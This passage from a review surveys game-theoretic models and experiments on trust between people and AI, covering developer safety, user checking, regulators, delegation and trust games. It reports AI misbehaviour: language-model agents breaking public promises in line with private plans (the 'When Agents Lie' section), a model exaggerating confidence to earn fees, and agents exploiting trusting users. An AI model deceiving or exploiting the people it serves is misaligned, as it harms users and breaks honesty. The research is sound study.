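| Never adopt | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Check every round, leave if unsafe | (3.6, 3.5) | (−0.48, 0.39) |
| The same, but check less after three good rounds | (3.81, 3.5) | (−0.48, 0.39) |
| The same, but check less after three bad rounds | (3.6, 3.5) | (−0.27, 0.39) |

The last strategy is a kind of lasting distrust. The user has left, but looks in occasionally to see whether the product has improved.

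An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who checks, because that user leaves after the first round. If everyone adopts at first, developers therefore do better by being safe once a little over 11 percent of users check, and this protects the users who never check as well.

While products are safe, vigilant users earn 3.6 or 3.81, less than the 4 earned by the users they protect, who never check. Users copy those who earn more, so the vigilant minority shrinks. Then unsafe products spread, users who never check start to lose, and those who check or leave do better again.

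Bashir and colleagues identify three simple outcomes that can last:

| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts | Unsafe products harm users |
| Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts | Unsafe products still benefit users somewhat, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Developers are safe and everybody adopts | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

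If unsafe products are harmful and the penalty is high, the first and last outcomes are both stable, and which one the population reaches depends on where it starts. Trusting strategies don't add any outcomes, but they can change which one the population reaches. In a simulation of a very large population with a penalty of only 0.1, low-cost checking led to safe products. When a check cost 0.5, product safety and user checking rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, then developers switched to unsafe products, and adoption collapsed.

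In the stable safe outcome that Bashir and colleagues find, users check nothing, because the penalty alone makes safety the better choice for developers. This outcome requires less of users than the paper's conclusion that they must never trust completely. It is stable only because the penalty applies whether or not a user has noticed a problem. If regulators rely on complaints to find unsafe products, users who never check would lower the expected penalty, which could make the safe outcome unstable.

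### Regulators who might not act

Earlier models treated trust as a single decision whether to adopt AI, but included the regulator as a player. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), regulators receive funding when people adopt AI, and each decides whether to spend money on enforcing the rules. In the basic version, enforcement earns regulators nothing extra, so they stop enforcing the rules and developers stop paying for safety. Users then adopt AI only if it would still benefit them despite being unsafe. Higher fines for unsafe AI make no difference, because regulators don't impose them.

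Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helps only some of the time. Enforcement makes developers comply, which leaves nobody to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe products return.

Users do better if they adopt AI only when the regulator is known to enforce the rules. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a diligent regulator earns 3.5 and a lax one earns nothing, so more regulators enforce the rules and developers comply. If enforcement costs 5, a diligent regulator loses 1 and the arrangement fails. Insisting on a good regulator can also leave users worse off when unsafe AI would still have been useful, because they go without it.

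The basic one-shot model never settles on safe, widely adopted AI, while the repeated model can. This difference comes from the repeated model's assumption that the regulator always acts. If every regulator in Alalawi and colleagues' one-shot model had to enforce the rules, safe adoption would be stable there too whenever the fine exceeded the cost of safety, which is the same condition as in the repeated game. Repetition adds a way for users to discipline developers themselves, which makes the cost of checking matter.

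### Who gains from an unchecked answer

Users also decide how much of a task to hand over. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Her employer cares more about failures than she does, and less about her effort.

With their default numbers and a task that takes effort worth 2, a worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Doing the task herself is worth 2.5 to her and 6.9 to her employer. Delegating it to the AI without checking is worth 3.1 to her and 4.9 to her employer. If she is bad at spotting the AI's errors, she delegates everything and checks nothing, so her employer gets 2 less than if she had done the task herself. A colleague who was equally valuable before the AI arrived, but is good at spotting its errors, checks enough to catch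 about 59 percent of them, which is worth 4.1 to her and 8.6 to the employer.

The switch is also abrupt. A worker who is bad at checking does every task herself if the effort per task is below 1.4, and delegates every task if it is higher. An employer could see careful work one month and none the next after a small change in the worker's circumstances.

Hila asks what happens when many people face this choice, and describes five ways of using AI that differ in how much of the thinking users do themselves. They can treat answers as prompts for their own reasoning, develop ideas jointly with the AI, audit each answer before using it, scrutinize only the answers for important tasks, or accept answers by default. People move between these as their trust changes, they notice errors, and checking becomes easier or harder. Those who mainly want to produce a lot will probably drift towards accepting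 answers by default, since fluent answers hide many of the errors that would otherwise discourage them.

Hila treats the collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma between responsible and careless use, but gives no numbers. To add some to the shop example, suppose 100 shops use the same purchasing agent. An owner can check an order after the goods arrive and report any fault, which lowers her payoff by 0.5. Her report comes too late to save that order, but it helps the developer improve the agent for everyone. If a share *k* of the shops check, an order is good with probability *k* and is worth on average 2*k* − 4(1 − *k*), or 6*k* − 4, to each shop.

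| | The other 99 check | None of the other 99 checks |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 1.5 | −4.44 |
| She doesn't check | 1.94 | −4 |

When every owner checks, each gets 1.5. An owner who stops checking saves 0.5 but makes the agent slightly worse, which lowers her own payoff by 0.06, so she ends up with 1.94. The other 99 owners also lose 0.06 each, nearly 6 in total. Each owner gains by stopping, however many others still check, but if they all stop, each gets −4.

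Being able to leave limits how much an owner can lose. Once fewer than two thirds of the shops are checking, even an owner who doesn't check would do better to order for herself and get 0. But if her outside option has fallen to −5, she stays and accepts −4. Free-riding has then made the agent bad, and the shops keep using it, with nobody checking, because leaving would be worse.

Whether checking becomes attractive again when products get worse depends largely on whom the check protects. In Bashir and colleagues' model it does, because a user who checks can leave before an unsafe product does her more harm. In the shop example it never does. Checking a medical answer before acting on it is closer to Bashir and colleagues' model, while correcting a shared database is closer to the shop example.

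### How lock-in holds

Hila describes three states a population could settle into. In "delegation lock-in", careful users give up checking because they can't keep pace with everyone else. In "stratified assurance", a lasting minority keeps checking. In the third, institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and show where claims come from. Judging by the 11 percent figure, a minority may be enough where developers fear losing customers. It would not be enough for the 100 shops, where each check improves the agent only a little.

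In Hila's formula for lock-in, a user's payoff is the quality of the output divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain for each person who works the same way. The added gain follows the economist Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies. Quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them.

The formula covers only one way of working, so explaining lock-in requires a second. Suppose there are 100 users, and each gains 0.05 for every user who works the same way, themselves included. Careful use has a quality of 4 and takes an effort of 2, which gives 2 before this shared gain. Careless use takes an effort of 1, and its quality falls steadily from 4 to 1 as more users adopt it. If all 100 are careful, each gets 2 + 5 = 7. If all are careless, each gets 1 + 5 = 6. A single careful user among 99 careless ones would get 2.05. The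 tipping point is about 43 careless users, above which the remaining careful users gain by becoming careless.

This is a coordination problem, not a prisoner's dilemma, although Hila uses both ideas to explain lock-in. If all 100 users agreed to be careful, none of them would want to go back, so a professional body might need to organise the change only once. The 100 shops face a prisoner's dilemma, so they would start to cheat on a similar agreement immediately, and somebody would have to keep enforcing it.

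A population can also get locked into a system that was meant to be the responsible choice. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community choosing between an AI that tries to make users feel satisfied and one that audits each request for harm and sometimes refuses. People undervalue the auditing AI until enough others use it for its record to become common knowledge. The community tends to drift back to the first AI unless adoption of the auditing one passes a critical level, after which the auditing one very probably takes over. Passing that level takes a run of chance switches to the auditing AI, which is more likely in a small community.

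Once everyone uses the audited AI, they never leave, even if its idea of harm turns out to differ from theirs. This is partly a result of the model's assumptions, since people switch only by copying a user of the other system, and no such users remain. A few people trying something else at random would make switching possible again, though that might not be enough to make the community switch back.

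### What copying leaves out

People who copy others go by past payoffs. A developer that looked ahead might behave safely until its customers stopped checking, like the patient exploiter, but Bashir and colleagues don't include such a developer. With their numbers, a developer that stayed safe for three rounds and then turned unsafe would earn about 24 over ten rounds if users still checked a quarter of the time, compared with 35 if it stayed safe throughout. If users stopped checking entirely after three good rounds, turning unsafe would earn it 37.8. Occasional checks therefore matter more against a developer with foresight than the model shows.

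Foresight could also help users. A large company that knew its own checks kept a supplier honest would keep paying for them, even though smaller customers earned more by free-riding. If it instead copied the customers who earned more, it would stop paying for the checks.

Rare disasters are a more serious omission. Suppose skipping a check saves 0.5 per order but carries a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000. Skipping then costs an average of 1 per order, twice what it saves. But if 100 shops skip the check and place 50 orders each, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them has yet had the disaster. In that case, anyone comparing results would see them all doing better than the careful shops and copy them. Han and colleagues and Bashir and colleagues use average payoffs, so their players respond to a rare loss as if it were spread evenly over every round. Real users would probably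 be slower to learn. And if the shops all run the same model, the flaw may hit them together, when there are few careful shops left to copy.

When Bashir and colleagues had players learn by trial and error instead of copying others, safe development survived higher checking costs because experimenting kept some vigilant users in the population. At a checking cost of 2, developers ended up unsafe when players tried a random strategy 1 percent of the time, but 56 percent of developers stayed safe when players did so 10 percent of the time.

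All these users also choose between adopting a product and going without, or between two systems at most. In a real market, someone who leaves an unsafe product can look for a safer one, which makes leaving more attractive if she can tell which products are safer. There may also be only a few developers, each large enough that one scandal could change how people see the whole industry. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of such publicised failures on developers' incentives as an open question. A scandal might make users check more, which would push every developer to be safer. It might instead drive users away from safe and unsafe products alike, so that even a developer that had paid for safety would lose customers.

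## How people and language models play these games

A scandal pushes AI developers to behave better only if users respond by checking more carefully or leaving. Researchers have had people play trust games for money with AI partners to see how they respond when an AI lets them down. Researchers have also had language models play against each other.

### Trusting an AI once

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players. In the trust game, each player starts with 5 units of money. The first player can keep all 5, which leaves both with 5, or send 2, which the experimenters triple to 6. The second player then returns anything from 0 to 6, so the first player gains by sending money only if she gets more than 2 back. Even when ChatGPT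 made the second player's decision, a real person received the money.

When ChatGPT decided for the second player, 62 percent of first players chose to trust, compared with 74 percent when the second player decided (73 percent in the preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, 2024). Each participant made both choices and got no feedback between games. Across the five games, people who had used ChatGPT before reacted to it about as badly as people who hadn't.

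Their caution was partly justified, because the version of ChatGPT used, from January 2023, often trusted others but returned little when they trusted it. First players earned less on average when ChatGPT took over the second player's decision at random. They received no feedback, so they couldn't have learned this from the games. People who weren't told whether they faced a person or ChatGPT behaved as if they faced a person. When participants could let ChatGPT decide for them whether to trust, more than half did.

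### Trusting it again and again

Tan, Li and Wu got a very different result in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (2025). Their 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six partners, choosing each time whether to invest. Pictures and labels presented the partners as humans or AIs, but a program decided whether each partner returned money, with a fixed probability of 25, 50 or 75 percent. At the start, people invested about equally in both kinds of partner. Over time they invested more often in the AIs, and they were less likely to stop investing in an AI after a loss. After a gain, they treated both kinds alike.

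Tan and colleagues fit these choices with a learning model in which a player estimates how well a partner pays and moves that estimate part of the way towards each new result. After bad results, players moved their estimates less for AI partners than for human ones. For example, someone with an estimate of 0.5 might lower it to 0.35 when a human fails to pay, but only to 0.45 when an AI fails to pay.

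Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient, but resilience is only useful if the partner is trustworthy. People gave up faster on supposed humans who rarely paid them back than on those who usually did. With the AIs, the return rate did not significantly affect how investment changed over time. In the running example, trusting a partner that cooperates a quarter of the time has an expected payoff of −2.5 a round, so this kind of patience would lead to losses.

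It would also weaken the threat to leave. Suppose that each time the agent exploits the shop owner, she leaves for good with probability *q* and otherwise carries on as before. An agent that always exploits her can expect 5/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*)), while one that always cooperates gets 2/(1 − *d*). It cooperates only if

*d* ≥ 3/(3 + 2*q*).

The threshold is still 3/5 if she always leaves, but it rises to 3/4 if she leaves half the time and to about 0.86 if she leaves a quarter of the time. The partners in this experiment followed a script, so they couldn't take advantage of anyone's patience, but a real agent might.

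### Why the two results can both be right

The extra investment in AI partners seems to come from how people react to losses, which they can do only in experiments that give feedback. People may feel betrayed when they lose money to a person, and they dislike betrayal more than bad luck, but they may see a loss to a machine as a malfunction. This can't be the whole explanation, because people don't always excuse machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people judge an unfair split of money as less appropriate when it comes from a machine acting for someone than from a human.

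Feedback also doesn't explain why one experiment found a gap in first impressions and the other didn't. Dvorak and colleagues asked each person to decide once for a human and once for ChatGPT, which may have encouraged different answers. Their sample was also much larger. The other experiment had only 148 people, so it could have missed a modest initial gap.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found both effects with language models as real partners. Its three studies had 975 participants in total. In each round, a "selector" with 10 points could invest them in one of two candidates or keep them. The experimenters tripled any investment, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 points to return. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Selectors met a new pair of candidates each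 round, so they could learn about bots or people in general but couldn't build a relationship with one partner.

In the first study, bots returned 19.1 points on average and humans 11.4. When the candidates had no labels, selectors chose both about equally often. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans, and underestimated what bots would return by more than 5 points. In the second study, when labels identified the bots, selectors chose bots 36 percent of the time and humans 53 percent in the first two rounds. In the second half of the game, they chose bots 54 percent of the time and humans 39 percent.

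Selectors avoided bots early on, although even in the first two rounds they expected at least as much money from bots as from humans. They may have felt uneasy about dealing with a machine, or preferred the other player's share to go to a person. Such motives make all these experiments harder to interpret. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people sometimes send money even when the other player can't return any, so the amount sent measures generosity as well as trust. A person may therefore send less to an AI just because they see no reason to be generous to it.

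Repeated play doesn't always remove a bias against AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three. Any two or all three could agree on how to split 12 points, and anyone left out got nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, though all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round, £0.73 against £0.88, and the gap did not clearly change over ten rounds with the same partners.

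Most of the gap came from worse terms. Players labelled as AI were in the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for the others. But a player facing one opponent with each label opened by offering about 2.5 points to the one labelled AI and about 3.3 to the one labelled human. This bias may have lasted because a bargainer whose low offer succeeds doesn't learn that it was a mistake, whereas a selector who tries a bot and gets 19 points back learns that avoiding bots was a mistake.

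### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and co-authors reported that Americans who expected their partner to cooperate were much more willing to exploit a machine than a person. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares those results with a repeat of the experiment in Japan. In the one-round trust game, both players get 30 points if the first player leaves. If the first player stays, the second can cooperate, which gives both 70, or exploit, which gives the second player 100 and the first nothing. Staying therefore earns the first player more points on average than leaving if the chance of cooperation is above 43 percent. About 400 people played in each country, some as first player and some as second. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

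| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| First players who trusted a human | 74% | 68% |
| First players who trusted an AI | 78% | 79% |
| Second players who repaid a human's trust | 75% | 66% |
| Second players who repaid an AI's trust | 34% | 56% |

People in the United States and Japan were at least as willing to trust the AI as a human. When the AI had trusted them, Americans reciprocated less than half as often as they did with a person. The gap in Japan was smaller and not statistically significant. Across this game and a prisoner's dilemma, players who exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 0.7 in the United States and 2.5 in Japan.

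These numbers matter for deals in which an AI helps first and people pay it later. An AI that trusted these American players would get about 24 points on average (0.34 × 70), less than the 30 from exit, so it would do better to refuse. In Japan it would get about 39 and should accept. An AI would therefore have some evidence for doubting people's promises, at least for small favours that no law or contract protects.

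The effect may be weaker when exploiting the AI hurts a person. In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, ChatGPT played on behalf of another person. Second players returned 2.35 units after ChatGPT had trusted them and 2.55 after a person had, a gap of only 8 percent. But when Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players were autonomous and others that they represented humans, the earnings gap was nearly the same, at £0.160 for autonomous AI players and £0.148 for those representing humans. Telling players that an AI represents a person may therefore not be enough to protect that person.

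The American and Japanese players also made their choices by the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People who now talk to AI systems every day might treat them better or feel even less guilt. The 2026 bargaining results suggest that familiarity has not removed the difference in treatment.

### Language models as players

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) points out that when people work with language models, the person is usually the first player and the model is the second. But many experiments use the model as the first player. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), for instance, a model plays a human character who decides how much of $10 to send, and in the repeated version its partner follows a script. This design can show how well a model imitates a trusting person, but it gives little evidence about whether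 the model would exploit one.

Experiments of this kind can still show how easily training changes a model's play. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained on descriptions of AI users as prosocial or antisocial. After ten exchanges in which the partner repaid them, the models trained on antisocial descriptions sent $7.30 to a generic person but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. Those trained on prosocial descriptions sent about $8.60 to either. After ten exchanges in which the partner exploited them, the models trained on prosocial descriptions sent $4.30, although they had sent nothing after three. It is hard to think of stable payoffs that would explain why they sent more after being exploited more often.

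The GPT-4o bots are better evidence about the second player's role. They got only a short introduction to the rules and no advice on strategy, yet they returned nearly two thirds of what they received. They also stuck more closely to their promises than the human candidates did. Five other leading models behaved similarly under the same instructions.

Language models look far less reliable in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of five agents, running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, played six different games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced publicly what it would do, and then chose its action after seeing the others' announcements. Nothing bound it to its word. When all five agents ran the same model, the share of announcements they broke varied enormously by game:

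| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (weakest link) | 96.7% (diner's dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (weakest link) | 61.9% (volunteer's dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishery) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others usually backfires. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each agent does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others order, but each gets a reward of 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

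An agent can break an announcement without exploiting anyone, so judging trustworthiness only by the rate of broken announcements can mislead. GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, so each got 2. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99.

The harm appeared when different models played together. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent averaged 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 and they averaged 2.37. Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, and it kept losing for all ten rounds. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, both models mostly announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one in the first round. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the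 expensive meal. Their ratings of trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although everyone still got the uncooperative payoff of 2. These ratings measured how predictable the others were, which is closer to reliance than to trust.

Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches matched their private plans. This looks like deliberate deception, though Shi and colleagues caution that the written plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice. The prompts may also have encouraged breaches. They included an instruction to maximise the agent's outcome, and the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ.

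### Who could leave

None of the agents in *When Agents Lie* could leave its group. If the Llama agent could have eaten alone for a payoff of 1, it would have earned more by leaving the four Claude agents, and each Claude agent would have lost the extra 0.62 it was getting at Llama's expense. Nobody knows whether the Llama agent would have left, or whether the Claude agents would have treated it better to keep it in the group.

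Experiments with human players usually offer a limited exit. The first players in the one-round games could decline to trust, and those in the repeated game of Tan and colleagues could stop investing in any round. In Jiang and colleagues' longest study, which lasted 18 rounds, selectors who couldn't tell bots from humans increasingly kept their points, while those who could switched to the bots. People who made larger errors in predicting what candidates would return were also more likely to withdraw. So people sometimes leave because they can't identify the good partners.

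These experiments don't show how an AI responds when the user can leave. The AI partners followed scripts, copied human averages or had no memory of earlier rounds, so the prospect of losing a user couldn't influence them. Few trust-game experiments with AI give people a real exit that the AI can anticipate. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the theory relies on the possibility of exit changing the AI's behavior.

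One way to test whether a language model responds to the threat of exit is to vary what it earns after the owner leaves. Suppose the model plays the shop's agent with the payoffs of the running example, the owner leaves for good after the first bad order, and each round has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. The threshold for cooperation is 0.6 if the model gets nothing after she leaves and 0.75 if it gets 1 a round from other work, so it should cooperate in the first case and exploit her in the second. A model that behaved the same way in both cases would not be responding to the threat of exit, even if it treated her well.

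### What such play can show

When a prompt gives a model 5 points for exploiting someone, the model receives no actual payment. Its training may have rewarded something different, such as answers that users like. A prompted game shows what the model does when asked to pursue points, as in the experiment where a model exaggerated its confidence to earn fees. This is useful evidence about a commercial agent whose developer tells it to maximise commissions, but much weaker evidence about an agent with hidden goals of its own, which might recognise a famous game and play generously. Models probably know these games. Dvorak and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's technical justifications for its choices come from academic writing about such games.

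Small changes in the prompt may also affect how a model plays. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a check that keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying how the prompt describes the player, the game and the history of play. If behaviour changes a lot between versions, the payoffs don't explain the change.

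Another problem is that people played for small stakes. The American and Japanese players could win at most about $2, and Jiang and colleagues paid bonuses of up to £9. A person who leaves $2 at risk with an AI may behave differently with her savings. For a language model, larger numbers in the prompt don't necessarily raise the stakes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tests three models on prisoner's dilemmas with larger and smaller payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the game's solution, so a model that plays differently is responding to something the theory leaves out. But even a model that played the same way at every scale might behave differently if it controlled a real bank account.

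Results about particular models also go out of date quickly. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT returned little to people who trusted it, while a May 2024 version of GPT-4o was more generous than the human players. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation varies between different companies' models and between generations of models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are no longer their makers' newest models, so how often they broke their word is a poor guide to what current systems do. The finding that the same model can be honest in one game and deceptive in another is more likely to last, because it held for all three models.

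Evidence about people should go out of date more slowly, but the experiments tell them what the other player stands to gain, which makes their task unusually easy. A shop owner may not know that her agent's developer earns a commission. If the agent exploits her by placing a bad order, she may think it made a mistake, report it and keep using the agent. The tolerance that Tan and colleagues found would then benefit the developer.

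People may also misjudge AI in the other direction. Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a laboratory game in which players pick numbers and try to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If all players reason it through fully, they all pick zero. People picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero, which suggests they expected the models to be more rational. An owner who expects an agent to be perfectly calculating might refuse to trust one that would have served her well.
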